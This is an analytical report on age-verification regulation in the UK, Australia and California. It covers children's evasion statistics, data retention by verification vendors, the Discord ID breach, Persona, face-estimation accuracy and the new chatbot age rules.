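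Children more often avoid age checks than defeat them. BMG Research found that 53% of children had deliberately picked a website, app or game because it had no check or an easy one. Of those who had got round a check, 51% (20% of all the children surveyed) said they had come across harmful content afterwards. A strict check on one service can therefore lead some children to use another that protects them less.

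Ofcom has revised its estimate of how many people in Britain use VPNs (virtual private networks, which can make a British user appear to be abroad). Its earlier figures, which BMG Research repeats, showed daily users of VPN apps doubling to around 1.5 million after the duties began, then falling to 900,000 by November 2025. Ofcom has since switched to another data supplier and now estimates 2.2 million daily users, up from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025, with use staying high after the first spike. The new figures no longer include the fall that seemed to show people getting used to age checks.

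Neither series separates children from adults. In an Ofcom survey from March 2026, 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Many of the extra million users are probably adults, some of whom did not want to prove their age. Among regular users of online pornography who said they had ways of bypassing checks, 96% gave a reason related to personal data.

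### What companies do with the data

In their responses to the information notices, companies also described how they handle the data they collect, and their answers varied widely. One pornography service said its supplier keeps face images and identity documents for up to an hour. A social media service said it generally stores data for 72 hours and never for more than 30 days. Another had cut how long it keeps photographs from seven days to three.

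The longer a service keeps age-check records, the more a thief can steal. A service that checks 10,000 people a day would hold about 400 people's records at any moment if it deleted them after an hour, and 300,000 if it kept them for 30 days.

Two social media services avoid most of this risk by running the face check on the user's device, so the image never reaches a server. The company receives only limited information, such as a pass or fail, the time and the method. Six pornography services said their outside suppliers pass on only the result. This keeps names and faces from the site, though the supplier still handles them.

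These are the companies' own descriptions, and Ofcom does not report inspecting their systems. Only a handful of services mentioned carrying out a data protection impact assessment, the formal risk study that should precede a sensitive use of data. Some people remain concerned about privacy. Organisations that gave evidence to Ofcom cited the leak of Discord users' identity documents, and one participant in an Ofcom study said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website".

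### Whether safety and privacy conflict

In a joint statement in March 2026, Ofcom and the ICO said that companies must comply with both online safety law and data protection law, and should not treat this as a trade-off. This is correct as a statement of law. A platform cannot use its duty to protect children as an excuse for collecting too much data, or use children's privacy as an excuse for letting them in.

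Better engineering can avoid some of the privacy loss from age checks. A company can delete a face image after an hour, or send the website a pass instead of a birth date, without making the age estimate less accurate. A company that keeps scans for a month when it could delete them the same day reduces its users' privacy for little or no added protection.

But the claim does not hold for the challenge age, because raising it to miss fewer 17-year-olds means asking more young adults for a second proof. Repeat checks, which Ofcom suggests services consider, also collect more data. Five social media services collect less by checking only people who ask for adult content. That leaves most of their users unchecked, which is acceptable only if the rest of the service is safe for children.

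In their joint statement, the regulators require an age-check method to be necessary and proportionate to the risk, and they do not expect services to use methods whose risks to people's rights outweigh the benefits. This test implies that there is a trade-off between those rights and the benefits of age checks.

Age inference makes it harder to weigh privacy against safety. Most social media services that use it told Ofcom they had avoided identity documents as their main method because these would mean collecting personal data from young users on a large scale. Ofcom now wants them to replace inference or add another method to it. A service could comply by replacing constant analysis of everyone's behaviour with a single face check on the user's device, which could improve both privacy and safety. It could also comply by keeping the analysis and adding document checks, which would subject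 users to both kinds of data collection.

### Checking for 16 instead of 18

In June 2026 the government announced a ban on under-16s using certain social media services, expected to take effect in spring 2027. It asked Ofcom to work out first how platforms could check whether users are under 16. Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October.

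Ofcom found that only four of the seven age-check methods that can work at 18 also work at 16: photo ID matching, digital identity services, bank checks and face estimation. The other three use credit cards, mobile operators and email addresses. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, points out in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip* that all four remaining methods rely on photo ID, either as part of the method or as the likely fallback when it fails. He calls Ofcom's assessment the most candid account a regulator has given of a social media ban. Ofcom also rejected relying on parents' consent, citing evidence that some parents give false ages to help their children gain access.

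Face estimation does little to spare users from showing documents because of the challenge age. Geist puts the average error of the best algorithms at nearly two years for teenagers, and Ofcom concluded that the challenge age for a limit of 16 would probably have to be over 18. With the hypothetical estimator above and a challenge age of 19, about 5% of 15-year-olds would still pass. About 88% of 16-year-olds, 79% of 17-year-olds and a third of 20-year-olds would need a second check, although all of them are entitled to an account.

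Teenagers are also less likely than adults to have a document to show. An article on a VPN review site, *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), reports that 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. They would probably have to get photo ID to use services the law allows them to access. Many adults would go through checks too, according to Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026).

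The ban would extend age checks from people who seek out adult material to people who want an ordinary social media account. The July privacy findings came from a narrower regime, in which most social media users never had to show their face or a document.

### How the law reaches chatbots

Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (November 2026). Parliament did not write the Online Safety Act with chatbots in mind, and the Act covers them unevenly.

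A chatbot falls under the Act if it lets users share content with one another, searches the internet or publishes pornography, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026). Many standalone chatbots do none of these things, so the Act doesn't cover them. In February 2026 Ofcom was investigating the social network X but declined to investigate xAI over its standalone Grok app. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, attributes the decision to this gap.

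Not every chatbot covered by the Act has to check users' ages. A pornographic chatbot must keep children out. A chatbot that counts only as a search service must protect children from harmful results, but Ofcom notes that neither the Act's child safety duties for search services nor Ofcom's code for them requires highly effective age assurance. Two chatbots that would give a 14-year-old the same romantic reply can therefore face different rules because of features unrelated to the reply.

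Two laws passed on 29 April 2026 give ministers ways to close the gap. Under the Crime and Policing Act, AI chatbots are set to come within the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). These rules mostly apply whoever the user is, so a provider can comply without learning anyone's age.

Under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, services could have to collect much more data. The Act lets ministers order specified internet services to keep out children below a chosen age, or to restrict particular features for them. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood expects the government to use its new powers to tighten its control of AI through secondary legislation, which ministers can make without a new Act. If ministers set a minimum age for a chatbot and apply Ofcom's standard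 for social media, the provider could not let users state their age and then rely on inference to check it. It would have to check the age of British adults before giving them access, usually with a document for anyone near the age limit.

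## The Discord breach and the identity documents behind age appeals

In autumn 2025 an intruder got into customer-support records at Discord, a chat platform, and may have copied identity photos belonging to about 70,000 people. British law had begun to require strong age checks on some services that summer, but Discord had these photos because users had appealed against decisions about their age. The appeals process gets much less attention than the checks themselves.

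### What the intruder reached

Discord first reported the breach on 3 October and said it included a "small number" of government IDs. Days later it put the number at roughly 70,000 users and named 5CA, a customer-service contractor, as the company the intruder had hacked, according to Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*.

The intruder wanted a ransom, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The records covered people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams. Besides the ID photos, they could include names, usernames, email and IP addresses, purchase history, the last four digits of a payment card and messages to support staff. Discord said the intruder did not get passwords or full card numbers. Anyone holding these records could still connect a person's face and legal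 name to their pseudonymous account.

The attackers claimed to have taken far more. According to TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach*, they told the news site BleepingComputer that they had spent 58 hours in the system and copied 1.6 terabytes of data on 5.5 million users, including 2.1 million ID photos. A Discord spokesperson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that these numbers were incorrect and part of the extortion attempt. The dispute remains unresolved, and both the attackers' reason to exaggerate and Discord's reason to count narrowly make it hard to rely on either account. Some users probably sent more than one photo, but that would not explain a thirtyfold difference.

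5CA also disputes Discord's account. According to the security company Bitdefender, 5CA said that the incident happened outside its systems, possibly through human error, and that it had not handled any government IDs for Discord. The companies may partly disagree about whose system the intruder entered. Discord said it had revoked the contractor's access to "our ticketing system", and the attackers claimed to have used the account of a support agent at an outsourcing firm. With a stolen login, an intruder could have opened Discord's records without breaking into 5CA's computers. This does not explain the disagreement about the IDs, because Discord says its vendor used the photos to review appeals.

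### How an appeal creates a stored document

According to an older Discord help page, users locked out after being reported as under age could appeal by sending the safety team a support request with a photo of themselves holding a photo ID and a piece of paper with their Discord username. Because these cases started with a report, an automatic age estimate did not necessarily cause them, but a wrong estimate can lead to the same kind of appeal.

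Suppose a service estimates a user's age from a selfie entirely on the user's phone and keeps no images. The software estimates that a 22-year-old is 16, and the service restricts the account. The user appeals, and because the same software might make the same mistake, the service asks for a photo of an ID. An employee has to compare the ID with the user's face and decide whether the ID looks genuine. Until someone is free to do that, the company has to store the photo with the account name and the user's explanation.

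A support desk already does this kind of work, so it is a convenient place to send appeals. It also gives many agents, often including contractors, access to users' messages, and it keeps old tickets in case a customer writes again. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reports in *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) that Discord had routed ID uploads for age checks through its general ticketing system. The service in the example would have kept its promise about selfies but still accumulated identity documents.

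A service can collect many IDs even if its face checks rarely make mistakes. If a check wrongly restricts 1% of 100 million adults, and one in ten of those adults appeals with an ID, the service receives 100,000 documents. *Discord Age Verification*, a guide from the parental-control company BrightCanary, reports that Discord may keep an ID sent in an appeal for up to 60 days after the support case closes.

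Some groups will have to appeal more often than others. EFF calls facial age estimation notoriously unreliable for people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with disabilities. Someone whose appearance does not match their ID may also fail the document check.

Adults who appeal against ChatGPT's age prediction also face a second check, which Persona runs for OpenAI. A few months after the breach, Persona was at the centre of a dispute about Discord.

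### The test of Persona

In early February 2026 Discord announced that it would give accounts teen settings by default and ask some adults to prove their age. Many users remembered the breach and objected. Discord replied that face scans would never leave the user's device and that its vendors would delete identity documents quickly, "in most cases, immediately after age confirmation".

Gioino's *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (2026) reports that an archived Discord help page described a different arrangement for some British users. They might be part of an experiment in which Persona would store their information for up to seven days. If they submitted an ID, everything except the photo and birth date would be blurred. Discord removed the mention of Persona around 15 February, according to heise online's *After user protests*.

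Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said the company had deleted the data from the test immediately after each check. If so, Persona kept the data for less than the seven-day limit. But users had to decide whether to take part based on what Discord told them beforehand, and Discord's general assurances did not match the notice for the experiment.

On 16 February three security researchers reported that they had found 2,456 files of Persona's source code on a public server, under a web address set up for US government work. The code listed 269 kinds of check. Some compared a selfie with pictures of politicians, and others searched for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. The code also contained tools for filing reports with financial-crime agencies.

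Unlike the 2025 breach, this exposure apparently involved no users' documents. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, wrote that the server was for testing and held no customer data. The files were a readable version of code that browsers already download when people use Persona. Harris acknowledged that the company had lacked a clear policy on publishing such files and said it disabled the server 24 minutes after its security team learned of the findings.

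Song told Gioino that the 269 checks were options for Persona's clients, and that a social media platform would not need the same ones as an employer running a background check. This is plausible, since many companies let clients turn on different features of the same product. It also means that a person taking an age check cannot see which other checks the client has turned on. Song said clients choose the checks, subject to extra review by Persona for the more sensitive ones.

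The researchers had also found a Persona server whose name referred to OpenAI and a watchlist database. Public security certificates showed that it had existed since November 2023. In *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026), one of the researchers, under the pseudonym vmfunc, published an email exchange with Song. Song wrote that the server compared names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, stored nothing and used no face data. He also wrote that Persona sent no data it processed for OpenAI to the US or Canadian financial-crime agencies.

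vmfunc could confirm the server's age but not Song's description of what it did. From the outside, a server that keeps data looks the same as one that deletes it. Song did put the claims in writing and supplied a signed statement, which gives Persona something to lose if they are false, but an outsider still cannot check them.

Song also said that Persona lets clients keep data for up to three years, that OpenAI's limit is one year, and that Persona schedules age-check data for deletion immediately after the check. According to OpenAI's help page, images from its age checks can be kept for up to seven days. These statements could all be true, since the one-year limit may apply to other identity checks and seven days may be a maximum. But users can't tell how long their data will be kept just from knowing that a service uses Persona.

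### What Discord changed after the dispute

On 24 February Discord postponed its global rollout to the second half of the year. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, explained the decision in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*. Discord had tested Persona in January, only in the UK, and decided not to continue. It now required every company that estimated ages from faces to do so entirely on the user's device, and Persona "did not meet that bar". Both companies told Gioino that they had ended the test before the researchers found the code, so the discovery does not explain why Discord dropped Persona.

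Vishnevskiy promised more ways to prove an age, a public list of vendors and their data practices, and an explanation of how Discord estimates ages automatically. He also said Discord had stopped working with the support contractor involved in the 2025 breach.

On 22 September Discord announced a revised system, which it planned to roll out over that week. The company now estimates most users' ages from signals such as how long their accounts have existed and what kinds of servers (Discord's chat communities) they belong to. Discord says that it does not examine messages or calls for this purpose, and that more than 90% of users will not have to confirm their age. Discord has over 200 million monthly users, so the remainder could still be almost 20 million people, though not all of them will want the adult features that require a check.

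Discord's method uses less of what people write than OpenAI's, which also considers the topics users discuss. It can still reveal private matters, because membership of a server for cancer patients or gay teenagers can suggest a person's health or sexuality. Discord says that laws in the UK, Australia and Brazil do not yet let it rely on this method alone, so adults there who want age-restricted content must verify their age through a vendor.

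### Many services, few vendors

Persona's clients include OpenAI, Roblox and the scooter company Lime, according to Gioino. Vishnevskiy names Reddit as another client, and Persona also handles identity checks for LinkedIn. Discord uses k-ID for most checks. k-ID offers a pass called AgeKey, which lets a person prove their age once and use the result on several services.

A specialist vendor can be safer than a support desk because it can keep identity documents separate from users' messages, delete the documents automatically and tell the platform only whether someone is an adult. EFF opposes the age checks but considers Discord's move to dedicated vendors an improvement.

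But a breach at a vendor that serves many platforms can also expose many more people. The breach at another identity-verification company exposed 153 million scans of driver's licences, about 2,000 times the number of people in Discord's count. A vendor may also be able to recognise the same person across several clients. Discord says that its vendors cannot connect an identity to a Discord account, but this depends on how each system works and what records the vendor keeps.

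Users have little independent evidence about how age-check providers handle their data. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a security study of age checks on adult websites in four European countries, says that most providers operate without audited guarantees about how much data they collect, how long they keep it or whether they link it. It concludes that many of the checks offer weak protection but create substantial privacy risks.

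### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Discord now lets many users correct a wrong age without sending a document to its support staff. Its current help page lists several methods, which vary by region and device. Users can take a selfie that the device analyses, let Apple or Google share an age range, or use a credit card. If one method gets their age wrong, they can try another in the app. They can also scan an ID, but k-ID handles the scan and, according to Discord, deletes it as soon as it confirms their age.

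The alternatives to scanning an ID still collect some data, though it is less sensitive. Discord says that for a card check, the payment company Stripe keeps the last four digits of the card number. Apple and Google can share an age range only if they already have information about the user's age. An 18-year-old without a credit card may have fewer choices and end up scanning an ID.

The change removes the support desk, the weak point in the 2025 breach, from many appeals. It is less clear how many people avoid submitting documents as a result. In February Discord promised to report how many users it asked to verify and which methods they used. Those figures would help, especially if they separated people correcting a mistake from everyone else. Users whom Discord bans for being below its minimum age still have to appeal separately, and the older instructions for such cases asked for a photo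 with an ID.

Estimating age from a face scan on the user's device has the clearest technical advantage, because the image never reaches a server. Researchers can partly verify this by monitoring what the app sends from their own phones, but they cannot check a vendor's promise to delete images that way. Running the estimate on the device does not make it more accurate, so people it misjudges still need another way to prove their age.

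Independent audits could check the deletion of the documents that remain, but the evidence that audits would prevent a breach like Discord's is weak so far. In its October 2025 statement, Discord said it would "continue to frequently audit" its vendors' systems, which implies that it was already auditing them when the intruder got in. Persona's exposed test server was separate from the system that assessors had examined for the US government's security programme, so that assessment would not have found the problem.

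A useful audit would have to cover appeals as well as the ordinary check. An auditor could submit test documents through both, wait until the promised deletion date, and search the vendor's storage, backups and support tickets for copies.

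## Australia's technology trial, under-16 rule and chatbot codes

Australia ran a large public test of age checks before it made social media companies use them. Parliament passed a law in 2024 to stop under-16s holding social media accounts. The test results came out in August 2025, the rule took effect on 10 December, and codes covering pornography sites and AI companion chatbots followed in March 2026. Most under-16s still use social media, and in one survey fewer than a third of them had ever done a face scan.

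### What the trial tested

The Australian government paid a British company that audits age-check products to run the trial. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) covers 48 providers and every main method, from document checks to parental consent. Roughly 1,250 to 1,300 people took part in tests at 11 schools across five states and territories, and "mystery shoppers" tried the products as ordinary customers would. The face-estimation tests covered 13 providers and used about 28,000 images.

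The company set out to learn whether the technology works in general, so it did not test every product or rank them. It had prior dealings with some participants. Its report lists its audits or certificates among the credentials of Yoti, Luciditi and other providers. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, reviewed the trial as an outsider. In his published statement, he praises the evaluation plan but does not discuss the results.

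### Face estimation near the age of 16

The face estimation volume of the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* gives results by true age for six providers at an age limit of 16.

| True age | Mistake | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | Accepted as 16 or over | 25% |
| 13 | Accepted as 16 or over | 38% |
| 14 | Accepted as 16 or over | 59% |
| 15 | Accepted as 16 or over | 73% |
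| 16 | Rejected as under 16 | 14% |
| 17 | Rejected as under 16 | 9% |
| 18 and over | Rejected as under 16 | 1% to 6% |

Even these figures overstate the technology's accuracy, because the trial left out two more providers that did consistently badly at this limit. If the software had guessed too high as often as too low, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed. Almost three-quarters did, so it tended to overestimate their ages.

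A challenge age would reduce these mistakes, but the trial found that, for a limit of 16, wrongful acceptances come close to zero only at an estimated age of 19 or 20. Most people aged 16 to 18 would then need a second check, as they would under Ofcom's later proposal for Britain. The report says that expecting face estimation to enforce an exact age is "a fundamental misunderstanding" of what it can do.

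The average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest, about 18% higher. The trial judged this acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", a US benchmark for hiring discrimination, which it interpreted as allowing a gap of up to 20%. But an average across all ages does not show how often the software wrongly accepts children just below the age limit, and the same report notes more wrongful acceptances among people with darker skin. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes a Guardian analysis of the trial's data that found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The trial found no consistent evidence of worse results for Indigenous users, but acknowledged that its subgroup samples were too small.

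### The verdict on privacy

The trial found "robust, appropriate and secure data handling practices" among providers. Most face-estimation products deleted the image straight after the estimate or never sent it off the device. Of the 24 age-verification providers, 18 gave the website only an answer such as "over 18".

The evidence for this verdict is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The testers could measure accuracy by trying products on people whose ages they knew. For data handling, they relied heavily on providers' privacy policies, written statements and interviews, and they said they could not examine 48 providers closely enough to confirm that any of them complied with the law. Tests can expose a wrong claim. The trial's profile of one provider, IDmission, lists an average error of under a year, then an error of more than 4.5 years in laboratory and school tests. A promise to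 delete photographs could be just as wrong, and reading the policy would not reveal it. The trial summarised Persona's policy as "minimal retention", but Persona's chief executive later said that clients could keep data for up to three years.

One of the trial's 12 findings reports "some concerning evidence" that, without specific guidance, providers were "apparently over-anticipating the eventual needs of regulators" for personal information in future investigations. Some were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace the steps a person had taken to verify their age. The trial warned that this could lead to unnecessary and disproportionate collection and retention of data, increasing the risk of privacy breaches. The chapter on age verification attributes the practice to a minority of providers and says it included keeping "full biometric or document data for all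 users", even when nobody had required or requested it. The trial does not name these providers or say how many there were.

Critics and the government drew opposite conclusions from the report. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* calls age assurance practical and achievable, and says the providers showed a strong understanding of the importance of privacy. *Preliminary findings of the Australian Government's Age Assurance Technology Trial*, by the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, had asked whether the preliminary findings were "privacy washing", since it was unclear how the trial had measured compliance with privacy rules. The group's chair, John Pane, resigned from the trial's advisory board in mid-August 2025 over those findings, according to its *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*. Pane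 told SecurityBrief Australia that the stored data was "an absolute nightmare" for privacy and security.

The group also accused the trial of failing to disclose the retention risk. This accusation seems unfair, because both the preliminary findings and the final report mention the risk. The group's complaint about method is stronger. The trial shows that companies can build age checks that keep little data, but it gives much less reason to believe that any particular company does so.

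### What the under-16 rule requires

Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia's new social media law beginning to have an impact* explains that the Act requires social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that children under 16 do not have accounts. A company has therefore not necessarily breached the Act if a 14-year-old has an account. The Act also requires that age-check data be destroyed, which addresses the concern raised in the trial about excessive data retention.

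A company can use several methods in turn, an approach known in the trial as *successive validation*. It might first infer ages from the account data it already has, then ask users whose age is still unclear for a selfie, and ask anyone whose estimate is close to 16 for stronger proof. Each step collects more sensitive data from fewer people, so a 40-year-old with an old account may never know about the check. The first step is the weak one, because a 13-year-old who gave a false birth date years ago won't be asked for a selfie unless the inference flags the account.

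Companies may not make government ID the only way to prove age, and must offer a reasonable alternative. New York has a similar limit. The rule protects people who have no documents or do not want to upload them. It is hardest to apply to those who need it most, 16-year-olds whom the software takes for 15, because the trial found few reliable records for checking a child's exact age without an identity document.

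Under one suggestion from the trial, providers could query official records, such as those held by schools or health services, without seeing them. A platform could then learn only that a user is over 16. Users would not have to photograph a passport, but school enrolment records would be used for a new purpose, deciding who may open an Instagram account.

### Accounts removed and children remaining

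Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. eSafety (2026) reported that they had stopped over 310,000 more by the start of March 2026. That makes about five million in total. Meta's *Our enforcement to date* (2026) puts the company's share at more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by 30 June.

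The first figure is weak evidence that the law "is working", although the prime minister and communications minister treated it as proof (Albanese and Wells, in *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted*). Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* reports the regulator's caution that the totals count accounts, not people, and that one child may have had several. The totals also depend on the platforms' judgement of who is under 16, so some of the accounts may have belonged to older users.

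eSafety surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before or around the start of the under-16 rule and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. The second survey covered 803 children. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) notes that the falls were statistically significant on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok in particular. Platforms were already removing accounts in early December, during the first survey, so the comparison may slightly understate the rule's effect.

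In the same survey, 81.5% of the children had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, so about four in ten had used one without reporting an account of their own. Some may have borrowed a login, and others may have watched YouTube without signing in, which the rule allows. The rule has reduced the number of children with accounts, but it has apparently reduced use much less.

Other surveys also found that most children remain on social media. One study put the share at 85% (Cornell, 2026, *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media*), and the data company Pureprofile found 78% (AdNews, 2026, *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban*).

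Pureprofile's survey also helps explain why. Only 31% of the children had ever had a face scan to verify their age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. That is roughly the share the trial's error rates would predict for a mix of ages. The low rate of scanning matters more, because more than two-thirds of the children had never had a scan. eSafety likewise found that most young people who already had accounts had kept them or made new ones, and it mainly blamed the platforms' poor use of age checks.

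For the same reason, the surveillance cost has probably stayed lower than critics feared, but none of these figures shows how many adults and older teenagers have already had to prove their age.

### Pressure for stricter checks

The government compares its under-16 rule to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers still drink, but few people conclude that the drinking age should be abolished. The comparison fairly answers the charge that a rule is useless if some people evade it, but it is less helpful on privacy. A bartender looks at a card and hands it back, and does not ask customers who are plainly middle-aged for one, whereas a platform that infers ages examines everyone's account and keeps the account data afterwards.

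Enforcement has become tougher since March, when eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. By October Australia was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government has also proposed doubling the maximum penalties and giving eSafety wider powers to demand evidence of the measures companies take (Telecompaper, *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law*). The rule is under challenge in the High Court, which heard the cases in November (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

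The proposed powers concern a company's measures, and the company could satisfy them by providing test results and error rates. But doubled penalties give companies more reason to hoard identity data, as some providers in the trial did, so regulators will need to enforce the duty to destroy that data as firmly as the age limit.

Apple and Google may offer a way to check more people with less data. In Australia, both are piloting an *age signal*, which tells an app the user's age bracket without revealing their birth date. eSafety is urging every restricted platform to accept the signal, and one check could then serve many apps. But the signal is only as accurate as the age that Apple or Google holds, and if a parent lends a child their phone, apps receive the parent's age.

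### The codes that reach AI companions

The Age-Restricted Material Codes cover material that Australian law reserves for adults, so their age limit is 18. Industry bodies drafted the codes, and eSafety made them enforceable by registering them. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says they focus on images and videos but also cover AI-generated material and companion chatbots. Most of the codes took effect on 9 March 2026, though some age checks had later deadlines, listed in eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*.

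| Service | What the codes require | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit or similar material | Block the material for everyone or check ages | 9 March 2026 |
| Pornography sites | Check ages | 9 March 2026 |
| Search engines | Check the ages of logged-in users | 27 June 2026 |
| App stores | Check the age of anyone downloading an app rated R18+ | 9 September 2026 |

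According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, the duty on companion chatbots applies to those that can generate sexually explicit material or high-impact violence, among other things. A provider can either prevent its chatbot from generating the restricted material or keep the material for adults and use age assurance. If it prevents the material, it does not need to know which users are children. eSafety says the codes also require companion chatbots to provide appropriate crisis and mental health information, which a provider can show to every user without checking anyone's age.

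A company that checks ages must use a method that is accurate, robust, fair and reliable, and must obey Australian privacy law. The service, not the government, manages the check. A company that breaches a direction to comply may face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* presents the codes as good practice that many large services already followed. Smaller companion services had further to go. In October 2025 the regulator sent legal notices to the providers of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. Most relied on the age a user typed in, according to CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*, and many lacked effective protection against sexually explicit content.

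eSafety says some of the four have since improved their age checks. Character.AI's owner told the regulator that it had made or planned three changes: age assurance, limits on open-ended chat with AI companions, and a system that analyses the sentiment of conversations (Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies*). These changes intrude on users' privacy to very different degrees. Limiting open-ended chat for everyone would need no data about age, while sentiment analysis has software examine what users write for signs of their mood.

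Aylo, which owns Pornhub, chose to remove explicit content instead of checking ages. It told eSafety that its free services in Australia would carry only "safe for work" material, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites*. eSafety called this a business decision and pointed out that Aylo had helped draft the codes. Adults who use these services don't have to prove their age, but they lose access to lawful material, and some will presumably look for it on sites that ignore the codes.

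It is too early to say whether the codes protect children who talk to chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that eSafety's survey found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. But the survey took place within weeks of the codes' start, and the codes aim to change what chatbots show children, not how many children use them. The finding does suggest that, by April, the social media rule had not pushed large numbers of children towards chatbots.

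## US chatbot laws: checking every user or protecting every user

In September and October 2026, California and New York enacted laws that let a chatbot company either find out which users are adults or treat everyone as a minor. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would instead require every user of an AI companion to prove that they are an adult. Acceptable evidence of age under the two laws and the bill ranges from a birth date that a parent types into a new phone to a government ID.

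### California's two options

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September. Its name recalls Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. An earlier state law gave minors extra protection only if the company knew they were minors, so companies had a reason not to find out users' ages. The new law removes that condition and requires a company to either "determine the age of a user" or apply the children's protections "to all users", according to the statute text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

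The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines by what they can do. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

Most of the protections start on 1 July 2027. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be sentient or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child gets one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no memory of earlier conversations, and only a parent can change these settings. A company that bars children avoids nearly all of these requirements, but it must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

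### An age typed in when the device is set up

To determine ages, Adam's Law relies on California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Suppose a parent sets up a phone for a 14-year-old. The operating system must ask for the user's birth date, age or both, and it converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When the teenager downloads and opens a chatbot app, the app must request an age signal from the operating system or app store, and it receives "13 to 15". The law then treats the chatbot company as knowing the user's age range, even if the company ignores the signal.

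This is still self-declaration, because nobody checks the birth date. But an adult is supposed to enter it once, when setting up the device, and it then applies to every app. If a parent does set up the phone, this should work better than asking a child for their age at each sign-up. A teenager who sets up their own phone can still enter a false birth year, such as 1990.

A company must disregard the age signal if its own records contain "clear and convincing information" that the user is a different age, according to the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). It is unclear whether a user telling a chatbot that they are 13 would qualify.

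The age signal reveals little to any one app, which gets no birth date, may not ask for more than the law requires, and may not pass the signal on for other purposes. But calculator and flashlight apps must request it as well as chatbots, so many companies with no rule about age will learn each user's age bracket. An app may also ask again later to stay compliant. If the answer changes from "16 to 17" to "18 and over" between two requests a week apart, the company learns the user's birthday to within a week.

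The Electronic Frontier Foundation believes the law is unconstitutional. EFF (2026) concedes that the law does not require age verification but predicts that fines of up to $7,500 per affected child will push operating system makers to verify ages anyway, leading to more ID checks and face scans. The law's good-faith clause makes this less likely, because a company that tries to comply is not liable for a wrong signal. A cautious company might still decide that checking documents is the safest way to show good faith.

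### The gap in the browser

Opening a chatbot in a web browser doesn't involve downloading an app, so the company receives no age signal for a student who does this. But if the student already has the company's app on the same device, the law treats the company as knowing their age when they log in to its website there. The original act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), treated the company as knowing the user's age however they reached the service. In 2026 legislators considered extending the system to browsers and websites but dropped the idea, and EFF withdrew its opposition to the amending bill.

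Adam's Law requires a stricter check when a chatbot company cannot get a user's age from the signal. The company must then meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's draft rules accept face analysis, government ID and cryptographic proofs of age, and reject self-declaration. The final rules are due by the end of 2026.

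An adult may therefore rely on an unchecked birth date in a chatbot's app but have to show a face or a document to use the same chatbot in a browser. Keeping the age signal out of browsers spared people from sharing their age bracket with every website, but it also removed the least intrusive way for chatbot users to show their age there. Companies can avoid many of the stricter checks by steering people to their apps.

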